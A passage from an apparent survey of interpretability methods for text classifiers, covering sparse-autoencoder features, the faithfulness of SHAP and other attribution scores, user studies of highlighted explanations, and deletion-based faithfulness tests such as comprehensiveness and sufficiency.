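The flip rates count only texts on which the feature was active. Averaging over all texts would make rare features look unimportant even if they determine the label whenever they are active. Coherence uses a separate language model to measure how similar the texts that activate a feature are to each other.

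HI-Concept's features often have more influence, but they are much less specific. The easiest way to create a feature whose removal flips many labels is probably to make it almost identical to the class. The explanation for a positive review would then be that the "positive" feature was active, which adds little to the label. Narrow features are more informative, but several often support the same label. If an article activates features for basketball, the Olympics and match scores, removing any one of them probably won't change the label Sports.

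Such redundancy also means that the flip rate understates what a feature contributes. Removing an active ClassifSAE feature left the label unchanged in at least 82% of cases, but the feature may still have made the label more likely. The change in the label's probability would be a better score for a list of features.

The coherence measure favours narrow features almost by definition, since texts about basketball resemble each other more than texts about sport in general. ClassifSAE's advantage over HI-Concept nearly disappeared on film reviews, which average 234 words. Its unadjusted similarity was 0.303 to 0.313, compared with 0.293 to 0.308 for HI-Concept. Long reviews cover so many topics that sharing one concept doesn't make two of them much alike, so the measure may not work well on them.

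ClassifSAE did slightly worse than a plain SAE on Mistral, with a flip rate of 11.3% compared with 11.6%. On Llama, however, its rate of 17.6% was well above HI-Concept's 7.3%. When Le Bail and colleagues tested the two additions separately, the joint classifier mainly increased the features' influence and the penalty mainly improved their coherence.

### From features back to words

To explain a single text, ClassifSAE first lists the features in $\mathbf{z}_{class}$ that are active on it. It then uses integrated gradients to divide each feature's activation among the words, the same way the method divides a logit.

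Le Bail and colleagues give the example of a news item that the classifier labeled World instead of Sports. It begins "Lithuanians deliver NBA stars another Olympic basketball dunking (AFP)". Three features were active, two of them associated with Sports. The third was associated with World and had a high activation, mostly because of "(AFP) AFP", the abbreviation of a news agency. The agency's name presumably appeared often in world news during training. A developer who saw this could remove agency names from the training data. HI-Concept's features gave no comparable clue.

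The explanation is plausible, and deleting "(AFP) AFP" and rerunning the classifier would test it. Le Bail and colleagues warn that gradient methods are noisy and often spread the scores over many words. The two steps also show only which words activated a feature, not how much the feature counted towards the label. "Associated with World" means only that the feature's average activation was highest on texts of that class. Setting each feature to zero and running the rest of the model would measure its effect on the label.

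In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) avoid this gap by building the classifier from the features. To detect AI-written text, they run a text through the language model Gemma 2, compute SAE features at four layers, and keep each feature's highest activation over all tokens. A logistic regression then adds up the weighted activations. As in the convolutional network, this is max-pooling followed by a linear layer, so every feature's contribution to the logit is exact. Each activation also belongs to one token, although its value may depend on other parts of the text.

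With features from a fine-tuned Gemma detector, the new classifier had an F1 of 96.8 on familiar data, against 98.0 for the detector itself. On a test set from different sources, both had an F1 of about 75, but a version with features from the original Gemma model reached 92.2. That version explains its own decisions well, but it can't explain the fine-tuned detector's decisions because it doesn't use that detector's activations.

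### Signs that may be wrong

Using a linear classifier's scores to explain the language model underneath is riskier. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with an SAE of 32,768 features. The paper trained a logistic regression on the features to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. SHAP then gave each feature a signed score for its effect on this classifier.

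The paper measured a feature's effect on GPT-2 itself by increasing the feature's activation (steering) and recording the change in the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. Over 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects. For direction, the correlation was −0.054, so the signs of the SHAP scores did not predict the direction of the effects. The weights of the logistic regression predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410.

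Part of the failure follows from averaging. The paper averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 sentences, and for a linear classifier this average is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean activation on the 2,000 sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean on 100 reference sentences. Both groups came from the same dataset, so the means differ mostly by chance. If a feature with a weight of 0.5 averages 0.28 in one group and 0.30 in the other, its score is −0.01, although the feature speaks for the positive class.

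Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, and they did somewhat better. In a test that removed features instead of strengthening them, and included only those active in each sentence, the correlation for direction was 0.144 with the sentence's own scores and −0.311 with the averaged ones. A correlation of 0.144 is still weak, but SHAP is exact for the logistic regression, so much of the remaining error may come from differences between that classifier and GPT-2, which had no classification task.

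How to read signed scores therefore depends on which model the list is supposed to explain. In a system like Dugan and colleagues', where the linear classifier makes the decision, the signs are correct by construction. If the language model makes the decision, a developer shouldn't use such scores to sort features into evidence for and against a class. Removing each listed feature and recording whether the model's score for the class falls or rises would be safer. The ranking is also somewhat doubtful, since with a correlation of 0.256, many features near the top could have little effect.

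The paper also tests the scores on sentences edited in ways with a known effect. For sentences with an added clause, such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, the scores had an AUROC of 0.792 for identifying the features whose activation had changed, where guessing gives 0.5. For sentences with their only sentiment word deleted, the AUROC was 0.520. The paper suggests that a deletion changes many features by small amounts. A list therefore shows the effect of adding a word better than the effect of deleting one.

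### Naming the features

A feature starts as only a number in a dictionary, so a readable list needs a description of each feature. Developers usually have a language model write the descriptions. Dugan and colleagues gave the model short passages from ten documents, chosen from across the range of the feature's activations, with the most strongly activating tokens marked. The model wrote a description of at most 20 words.

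To check a description, they asked the model to predict from the description alone how strongly each of 50 documents would activate the feature. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Their strictest comparison kept only features with a score above 0.7, because a feature's contribution is hard to interpret if its description is wrong. For the best version of the classifier, this filter left the F1 on the test set from different sources at 92.2. For a version with a ready-made SAE, it lowered the F1 from 88.9 to 80.9, so some useful features had no accurate description.

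Liu and colleagues showed the model the scores of its previous descriptions and asked for a better one, up to five times. For neurons, this raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, but the final averages were only 0.39 to 0.66, even with a separate description for each meaning.

Short passages can also omit the text that activates a unit. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper therefore describes units by their place in an attribution graph, which links the input tokens, internal units and output logits. Each link's weight estimates how much one item influenced another. A unit gets one score for every input token, showing where its activation came from, and one for every likely output, showing which logits it raised or lowered.

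ADAG groups units with similar scores and has language models describe each group. For questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the groups include one for Texas and one that favours the answer "Austin". On eight such groups, descriptions written by people and by a language model predicted the input scores about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 for people and 0.77 for the model. The model's descriptions predicted the output scores better, at 0.81 against 0.65 for people. The comparison favours the model somewhat, because Arora and colleagues generated several descriptions and kept the one with the best score.

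Separating input descriptions from output descriptions seems particularly useful for a classifier. "Active on news-agency names" and "raises the logit for World" are different claims about the same feature, and a reader of the basketball example needs both. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, similarly distinguishes between the claims that a feature predicts sentiment, that it can be used to steer sentiment, and that it takes part in the model's decision about sentiment. Each claim needs its own test. The survey treats every description as a hypothesis to be checked against texts that resemble the supposed concept but shouldn't activate the feature.

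*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same issue for a method that describes a whole set of activations in a sentence. A second model checks the sentence by trying to rebuild the activations from it. If it succeeds, the sentence contains enough information to identify the activations but may still be wrong about what they cause. Checking that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

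### All the features active on one text

Thousands of features are too many to read through, even with good descriptions. Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool that helps people find the interesting ones. A user chooses a predicted label and a correct label, and SAEfarer ranks the features by how often that combination occurs among the texts that activate them. For example, choosing Business as the predicted label and Sci/Tech as the correct one brings up features connected with that mistake. For each feature, the tool shows passages that activate it, its relation to the predicted probabilities, and a box for trying other text.

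These rankings describe the classifier over a whole dataset. A feature that often accompanies mistakes doesn't necessarily cause them, since some texts are hard to classify for other reasons.

Kerrigan and colleagues tried SAEfarer with five doctoral students who work on interpretability. The students found the rankings helpful, but most also wanted to see all the features active on a given text, which is a prediction-level explanation. They also had trouble with the short passages, because copying one into the box didn't always reproduce the activation if words outside the passage had influenced it. Some students doubted the quality of the SAE because some features had no clear meaning.

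With eight active features per token, a news item of 38 tokens has up to 304 active features, so a display would have to combine or filter them. ClassifSAE avoids this by using a single position and a small subset of features, so its explanation of the basketball item had only three entries.

### What the features leave out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and a list of its features omits whatever the error contains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that, in language models, a linear function of the original activations could predict more than 90% of the variation in the error's size, so the error isn't just random noise. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions also made the models' predictions worse.

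Newer results suggest that the usual accuracy figures hide much of the error. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction can account for almost all the variance in a model's activations, so an SAE that reconstructs this direction gets an excellent score even if it does poorly on everything else. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across all the models tested, the share missed ranged from 12% to 33%.

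A concept can also be missing from the list even though the SAE has a feature for it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) discusses two such problems, which may get worse in larger dictionaries. Splitting divides a broad feature into narrower ones, such as sport into basketball and tennis. Absorption keeps the broad sport feature but makes it less active on texts about basketball, because the basketball feature partly replaces it. If "sport" isn't in the list for an article, the classifier may still have used the concept.

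For a classifier, the share of labels that stay the same after reconstruction is more informative than explained variance, because some of the lost information may not affect the label. When Le Bail and colleagues applied a plain SAE to Llama's classification of tweets by sentiment, only 70.5% of the labels stayed the same, compared with 93% for ClassifSAE. A developer can run the same check on a single text. If the label changes, the features can't account for the decision, but even if it doesn't, the reconstruction error may still have contributed to the logit. When comparing neurons and SAE features, Arora and colleagues included this error as a separate item if its attribution score was high enough, and a list for readers could include it in the same way.

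## How are these explanations displayed, and what do readers learn from them?

Attribution scores are usually shown to readers as coloured text, a ranked list or a table, and each format leaves out some information.

### Coloured text, lists and tables

Highlighting colours the words of a text according to their scores. A darker colour usually means a higher score, and a second colour can mark counter-evidence. Each word stays in its sentence, which helps when the context changes its meaning. In the review of the kitchen tongs, a reader who sees "comfortably" in colour can also see that the handles "didn't fit comfortably".

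But a word can have only one colour, even if it belongs to several ngrams. In the invented film review with the linear classifier, "not bad" added 2.1 to the logit, "bad" subtracted 1.6 and "not" subtracted 0.4. If the display splits the 2.1 equally between the two words, "not" gets +0.65 and turns green, and "bad" gets −0.55 and turns red, although the three ngrams together added only 0.1. The colours leave out the bias of −0.3 because it belongs to no word.

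If a program gives the highest-scored word in every text the strongest colour, a review with weak evidence can look the same as one with strong evidence. Printing the class probability next to the text reduces this problem.

A ranked list makes the order and direction of the evidence clear, and a repeated ngram takes up only one row, but the list leaves out the context. In the tongs example, LIME's top evidence for the positive label was "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", and its top counter-evidence was "not", "else" and "someone". Anyone who read only this list would think the tongs were comfortable. The list also splits one phrase, "Hope this helps someone else know", between the two sides. Without scores, a reader can't tell whether the third item mattered nearly as much as the first or hardly at all.

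A table of filters, classes, ngrams and slot scores, like the one for the two product reviews, is the most exact display. A developer can check every number in it and see which word of an ngram produced the score. But it needs a row for each filter, and it doesn't show where the ngrams were in the text. The scores also mean little without something to compare them with. Jacovi and colleagues provide that comparison in a second kind of table, which lists each filter's best ngram in the whole corpus and the best score that any combination of words could get:

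| Best ngram in the corpus | Slot scores | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 5.47 + 0.97 + 0.87 | 7.31 | 10.28 |
| a mediocre product | 0.35 + 3.11 + 3.45 | 6.91 | 8.42 |
| utterly useless . | 2.03 + 3.49 + 0.81 | 6.33 | 7.96 |
| a minor drawback | 0.88 + 1.85 + 3.38 | 6.11 | 9.27 |

Compared with the first row, a winning ngram that scores 3 under the same filter looks like a weak match. The row also shows what kind of phrase the filter usually detects.

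Interactions between words are harder to display. Sun represents them as a matrix with a score for each pair of words. A text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, so a display can show only the strongest few, perhaps by drawing lines between the words.

### Nine methods and three tasks

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine methods on their convolutional networks with a hidden layer to find out what people can do with such explanations. Three methods used single words (LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT), and four used ngrams (LRP and DeepLIFT again, plus Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees, which both trace activations back to ngrams). The other two were baselines that picked words or ngrams at random. One network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics.

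Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified, and showed at most three pieces of evidence per explanation. With nine methods, this made 900 questions per task and dataset. For the reviews, three crowdworkers answered each question. For the abstracts, one person with a degree or postgraduate training in a relevant subject answered each question. In total, 367 people took part for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scored −1 if the participant was confident and −0.5 if not. In the first two tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0.

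In the first task, participants saw a text with highlights from two networks that had given it the same label, and chose the more reasonable network. One network had been deliberately trained to be worse. For the reviews, it was trained for one pass over the data instead of eight, which lowered its macro-F1 from 0.90 to 0.81. For the abstracts, its training data covered only one narrow topic per subject. The task measures whether people can use explanations to spot a bad model when they have no labelled data to test it on.

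In the second task, participants saw only the evidence, without the text, and guessed the document's class. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction, even when the network was wrong. All these predictions had a probability above 0.9.

The third task used predictions with a probability below 0.7. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, the evidence and the counter-evidence, but again not the text. They had to give the true class, as someone might when asked to review an uncertain prediction.

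| Method | Worse model: reviews | Worse model: abstracts | Guess the prediction: reviews | Guess the prediction: abstracts | Correct the label: reviews | Correct the label: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random ngrams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
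| LRP, ngrams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| DeepLIFT, ngrams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

On the reviews, no method clearly beat the random baselines at showing which network was worse. The crowdworkers also barely agreed with each other; their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 complete agreement. The task may have been too hard, since a network with a macro-F1 of 0.81 presumably uses sensible words most of the time. On abstracts that both networks classified correctly, LRP and DeepLIFT with ngrams did somewhat better, at 0.24 and 0.22.

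When two explanations were about equally good, participants preferred the one with more pieces of evidence. This probably hurt the decision trees, which tend to list fewer ngrams for the better network. Participants also said they sometimes marked down strange-looking fragments, such as one that ran from the end of a sentence about a "greedy algorithm" into the start of the next. They would probably also have penalised "perfectly . very" from the trace of the product review, although it was faithful. A display could show only the highest-scoring word of such an ngram.

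### Why guessing the class is not a test of faithfulness

The second task has the clearest results, with LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees far ahead on the reviews. But the task doesn't test whether an explanation reflects how the network reached its prediction. A program could look up the prediction and pick the three words in the text that a sentiment dictionary rates as most typical of that class. People would then guess the prediction nearly every time, although the program had never examined how the network reached it. The physician's ratings of CAML's snippets had the same limitation.

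A faithful list can also fail to help readers guess the class. For the tongs, word-level LRP listed "are", "not" and "6" as evidence for positive. Nobody could guess the class from these words, but we can't tell from this whether LRP misdescribed the network or the network relied on them.

The task does measure whether the listed words distinguish the predicted class from the others. On the reviews, LIME scored 0.74 for correct predictions and 0.64 for wrong ones, while word-level LRP scored 0.26 and −0.01. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME did well because it looks for words whose absence lowers the probability of the predicted class. In an accurate model, such words are usually related to the class.

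The length of the fragments also mattered. On the abstracts, random ngrams scored 0.29, while the words chosen by LRP and by DeepLIFT both scored 0.26. A few neighbouring words from an abstract often reveal its subject, whichever method picked them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore recommend showing the words from LRP and DeepLIFT with their context.

The averages near zero in the third task seem to have arisen because participants mostly agreed with the class on the screen, whether or not it was correct. With random words as the explanation, they scored 0.53 on the reviews when the network's prediction was correct and −0.43 when it was wrong. Half the predictions were wrong, so someone who always agreed with the same confidence would average exactly zero. The explanations rarely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

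LRP with ngrams did best on the abstracts, sometimes because its evidence for a wrong class was unconvincing. For example, the network gave one computer science abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and 0.07 for computer science. The evidence listed for physics was "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised these as computer science and confidently chose the right class. LIME was better at finding words that suited each class, which may have left participants undecided.

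### How people misread highlights

Even a simple highlight may not convey the score behind it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red. The participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been "to the model", from 1 to 7. There was no model, and the researchers had chosen the shades at random, so any influence on the ratings other than the shade had to come from the text, the display or the readers. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these influences.

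Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the highlights as intended. However, among words in the same shade, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings than words of the same shade in short sentences, and ratings rose steadily over the 150 sentences.

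Participants' own opinions also influenced their ratings, and they rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral ones. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. This is worrying because an odd item in a faithful explanation is often the one a developer most needs to notice.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and then with 60 people and real integrated-gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies, but the other effects were less consistent. For example, a word's position in the sentence and its capital letters mattered only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later confirmed the effects of word length and capital letters in Wikipedia text, with both random scores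 and SHAP values.

In two of the studies, readers rated a word higher if it was shaded darker than the other words in the sentence. This isn't clearly a mistake, because a reader who wants to know which words mattered most in the text has good reason to compare them.

Replacing the colours with a bar for each word removed the effect of word length, because every bar had the same width and a scale from 0 to 1. It did not remove the effect of rank. The other remedy was to lighten the shades in advance for words that people tend to overrate and darken them for words they underrate. This stopped the drift over the session but introduced a new distortion related to word length. Bars seem the safer choice for short texts, though they would take up a lot of space in a long review.

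Readers can also misinterpret the words that aren't highlighted. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a tool that highlights fallacious arguments on web pages, and one participant noted that people might assume everything else was fine. Readers of a classifier's explanation may make the same assumption, for example when max-pooling gives all the credit to one of two similar complaints and the other is left unhighlighted. The tool's developers suggest showing highlights only after the user asks for them. For a classifier, marking the runners-up in a pale colour might help more, although some of Schuff and colleagues' participants treated very light shades as no colour.

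### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation that helps someone understand a model should help them predict its behaviour on new texts. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates and a recurrent network that classified sentences from film reviews. In the first test, students studied 16 sentences with the network's predictions, then predicted its labels for new sentences. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations and predicted the labels of the new sentences again. In the second test, they saw a sentence with the network's label and predicted its label for an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original label.

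In this design, the students never saw explanations for the inputs whose labels they had to predict, so the explanations couldn't reveal the answer. The network was also wrong on half of the sentences, so guessing the true sentiment didn't help. Some earlier studies lacked such controls. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which people predicted the output from the explanation alone and did well with attention and deletion scores, but their task was close to the second one above.

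Without explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on text. LIME raised this by 0.99 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.6 points. The study found no evidence that LIME helped on text, but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. On a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points, a significant improvement. Every row of a table has the same few columns, so what a student learns about one row carries over to the next, whereas a new sentence contains mostly different words.

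The edited sentences show how a list of words can mislead readers. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the label changed to negative. LIME had listed all three original words, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the constant term was 0.91. A student reading these numbers would expect the label to stay positive. The display did include the constant, which showed that the listed words explained little of the prediction. Highlights scaled to the strongest word would have made the same scores look like real evidence.

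Students rated LIME highest of the five methods on text, at 4.78 out of 7, for showing why the system "thought what it did". But higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking users to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

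*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model instead of people to predict another model's outputs. Among explanations based on attribution scores, naming the most important sentence helped more than naming smaller pieces of text. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose added very little. The result for sentences fits the advantage of ngrams over words in several of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's comparisons, but a language model may not read explanations the way people do.

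### Making decisions with highlights

Most users of a classifier want to make the right decision rather than predict its output, and that includes ignoring the classifier when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this with 1,626 recruits in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Two of the three tasks were to judge the sentiment of beer reviews and book reviews with the help of a RoBERTa classifier and LIME highlights. About 100 people in each group judged 50 reviews. The classifier was right on 84% of them, about as often as people working alone, so participants could not earn the bonus for exceeding 90% by simply following it.

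On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the classifier's label and confidence they reached 89%, which was also better than the classifier alone. When highlights were added, they reached 88%. The highlights made no significant difference on book reviews either. Phrases chosen by one of the researchers did no better than LIME's, so the quality of the automatic highlights was probably not the main problem.

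Two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. On beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the predicted class made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People seem to have taken the highlights as a reason to accept the label. On book reviews, the same highlights improved people's accuracy on the classifier's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

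Highlighting counter-evidence in a second colour might counteract this. Bansal and colleagues tested a display that added the second colour only when the classifier's confidence was below its median, about 89%. People then agreed with the classifier less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label for each text, which was right for 16 of the 20 texts in each condition. Depending on the condition, it also supplied highlights, written reasons or both. GPT-4 chose the highlights itself when asked, so they were self-explanations rather than attribution scores.

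| | Tutors: label only | Tutors: with highlights | Online: label only | Online: with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70.3% | 70.7% | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong decisions when GPT-4 was wrong | 66.0% | 65.4% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Seconds per text | 5.9 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 12.6 |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed wrong labels, but people took almost twice as long when they saw highlights. Written reasons increased over-reliance. Tutors made wrong decisions on 75% of GPT-4's mistakes when they saw written reasons, up from 66%, though these percentages are based on only four mistakes per person and condition. Both groups would have done better by accepting every label, since 80% of the labels were correct.

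People still often prefer written explanations. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. They then prompted a language model to explain a classifier's labels using the cues those people had mentioned, such as detail about personal experience and a coherent story. In a test with 166 people, these explanations did better than LRP highlights on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

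Highlights were at a disadvantage here because fake and genuine reviews use much the same words, so the highlighted words often have no obvious connection to the label. But an explanation written to match people's own reasoning may be plausible without being faithful to the classifier's. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely on the AI more, and that much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong.

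Many users may barely read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) studied 283 people online, 74 of whom saw explanations that highlighted data, while others saw written text, bar charts or no explanation. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. A short list with the strongest item first seems better suited to such readers than a long text highlighted in many pale colours.

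Highlights suit content moderation because people still make most of the decisions. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), X reported in 2024 that automated systems handled only 0.25% of the posts that users and systems had flagged for hate speech. In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), Reddit moderators tried Needle, a tool that adds toxicity scores and highlights to long discussions. Four said the toxicity detection made harmful comments much easier to find, and three said highlighting helped them catch comments they might have missed. One expected to get through threads much faster.

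The study did not measure time or accuracy, so these are impressions. They don't necessarily conflict with the slower decisions in Chen and colleagues' study. Needle's highlights help a moderator find a few comments among hundreds, whereas the highlights on praise gave people more to consider in a short text they had to read anyway.

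## How can one test whether the listed ngrams drove the decision?

A developer can test whether the listed ngrams drove the decision by removing them from the text and running the classifier again. If they did, the output should change. User studies can't establish this, since they only test whether people can work with a list.

### Deleting the list and keeping only the list

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) defined two such tests in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that explain their predictions with extracts from the input. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the listed words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when someone deletes the listed words, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain:

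$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

A faithful list should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is awkward, because a lower number means that the words are closer to being sufficient.)

Suppose a classifier gives a product review a probability of 0.92 of being negative, and the explanation lists "did n't work" and "a bad product". Removing these two phrases lowers the probability to 0.35, while keeping only the phrases gives 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. The label depended on the phrases, which by themselves nearly reproduce the original probability.

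A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the same review also contained "stopped working", deleting the two listed phrases might lower the probability only to 0.85. Comprehensiveness would then be only 0.07, although the listed phrases would still be almost sufficient. The list is incomplete because "stopped working" also supports the decision, much as a runner-up can replace a deleted ngram under max-pooling. The opposite happens if a review contains "not good" and the list contains only "not". Comprehensiveness is high because deleting "not" turns the complaint into praise, but "not" alone gives the classifier little evidence.

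Both measures use the class that the classifier predicted, even when that prediction was wrong. If a developer used the correct class for a misclassified text, deleting the words that caused the mistake would raise that class's probability, and a faithful list would get a negative comprehensiveness.

Longer lists usually do better on both measures, since deleting half of a review will damage almost any prediction. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average the results over lists containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. This average still needs a baseline. In Delaunay's tests of a small open model on pairs of sentences, KernelSHAP had an average comprehensiveness of 0.658, while a random ranking of the words had 0.195, so about 0.2 of the drop occurs whichever words one deletes. In the example above, it would be sensible to delete six random words several times and compare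 the drops with 0.57.

A method may also look best simply because it uses the same units as the test. Delaunay also measured comprehensiveness in logits, which keep falling where a probability close to 1 barely moves. Across four models, a version of KernelSHAP calculated from logits did significantly better than the ordinary version when comprehensiveness was measured in logits, but not when it was measured in probabilities.

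### The problem of texts with holes

The main objection to these tests is that a text with words removed is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The probability may fall because evidence was lost or just because the text is now unnatural. The problem is probably worse for the sufficiency test, which may cut a 200-word review to five words.

The results depend on how words are removed. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask token instead of deleting them, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness on the sentence pairs fell from 0.658 to 0.584. Delaunay attributes this to the mask token, which was not in these models' original training data. Masking also made the drop for random words about 0.1 larger, so KernelSHAP's lead over them shrank by more than a third, from 0.46 to 0.29.

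The ranking of the methods changed less. Leave-one-out ranked below the other methods with both kinds of removal. LIME was slightly ahead of KernelSHAP with deletion (0.663) and slightly behind with masking (0.577). These differences are probably too small to be worth interpreting.

Fragments can also make a classifier too confident. On medical notes, Delaunay asked the model whether the patient needed immediate care. KernelSHAP's top words alone gave a higher probability than the full note, so its sufficiency was negative (−0.108). Delaunay attributes this to neutral and distracting sentences diluting the evidence. That is plausible, but the model might also be overconfident about any text made up of a few alarming words, and sufficiency can't distinguish between these explanations.

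Sufficiency may also be a poor way to compare explanations of two different classifiers. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, fine-tuned a legal version of BERT on human-rights cases, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty left classification performance unchanged but worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The worse scores could mean that SHAP explained the penalised model less faithfully, or only that this model needs more context to reach the same probability.

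### Making missing words normal

One answer to the objection is to retrain the model after the removal, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) do in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For text, this would mean deleting the highest-scored words from every training and test document and training a new classifier on what remains. Because the new classifier has been trained on texts with missing words, a loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted words contained information about the label.

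But the new classifier is different from the one that made the decision. Suppose the original classifier relied on "dvd", and most reviews containing "dvd" also contain "great". With "dvd" deleted, the new classifier can learn to use "great" and be just as accurate. The test would then suggest that "dvd" was unimportant, although the original classifier depended on it. Retraining also evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it can't confirm the explanation of one review's classification.

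Another reply is to train the model on incomplete text, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling. They masked a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and argue that missing words are therefore normal for this model. But random masks differ from those in a deletion test, which removes the strongest evidence and leaves everything else. This difference between training and test inputs is surely smaller than for a classifier trained only on complete texts. A developer could train an ordinary classifier in a similar way, but this doesn't help with one already in use.

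Other tests use attribution scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities instead of sharply dividing words into listed and unlisted. To measure sufficiency, they keep each word's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, they reverse the probabilities, so that high-scored words are the most likely to be zeroed. Both measures average the change in the model's output over many random draws and scale it so that higher values are better.

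This makes the comparison unfair, because a method that gives high scores to all the words keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the expected number of words kept in film reviews ranged from 8 to 80, depending on the method. Random scores kept 80 words and had the second-best sufficiency of eight methods, ahead of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, although they contained no information about the model.

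Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores of a text to the same power $\alpha$. They choose $\alpha$ so that the average of the $m$ scores equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09 average 0.35. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which average 0.55. The words' ranking by score stays the same, but the test now keeps 55% of the text on average. Huang and Chan repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%.

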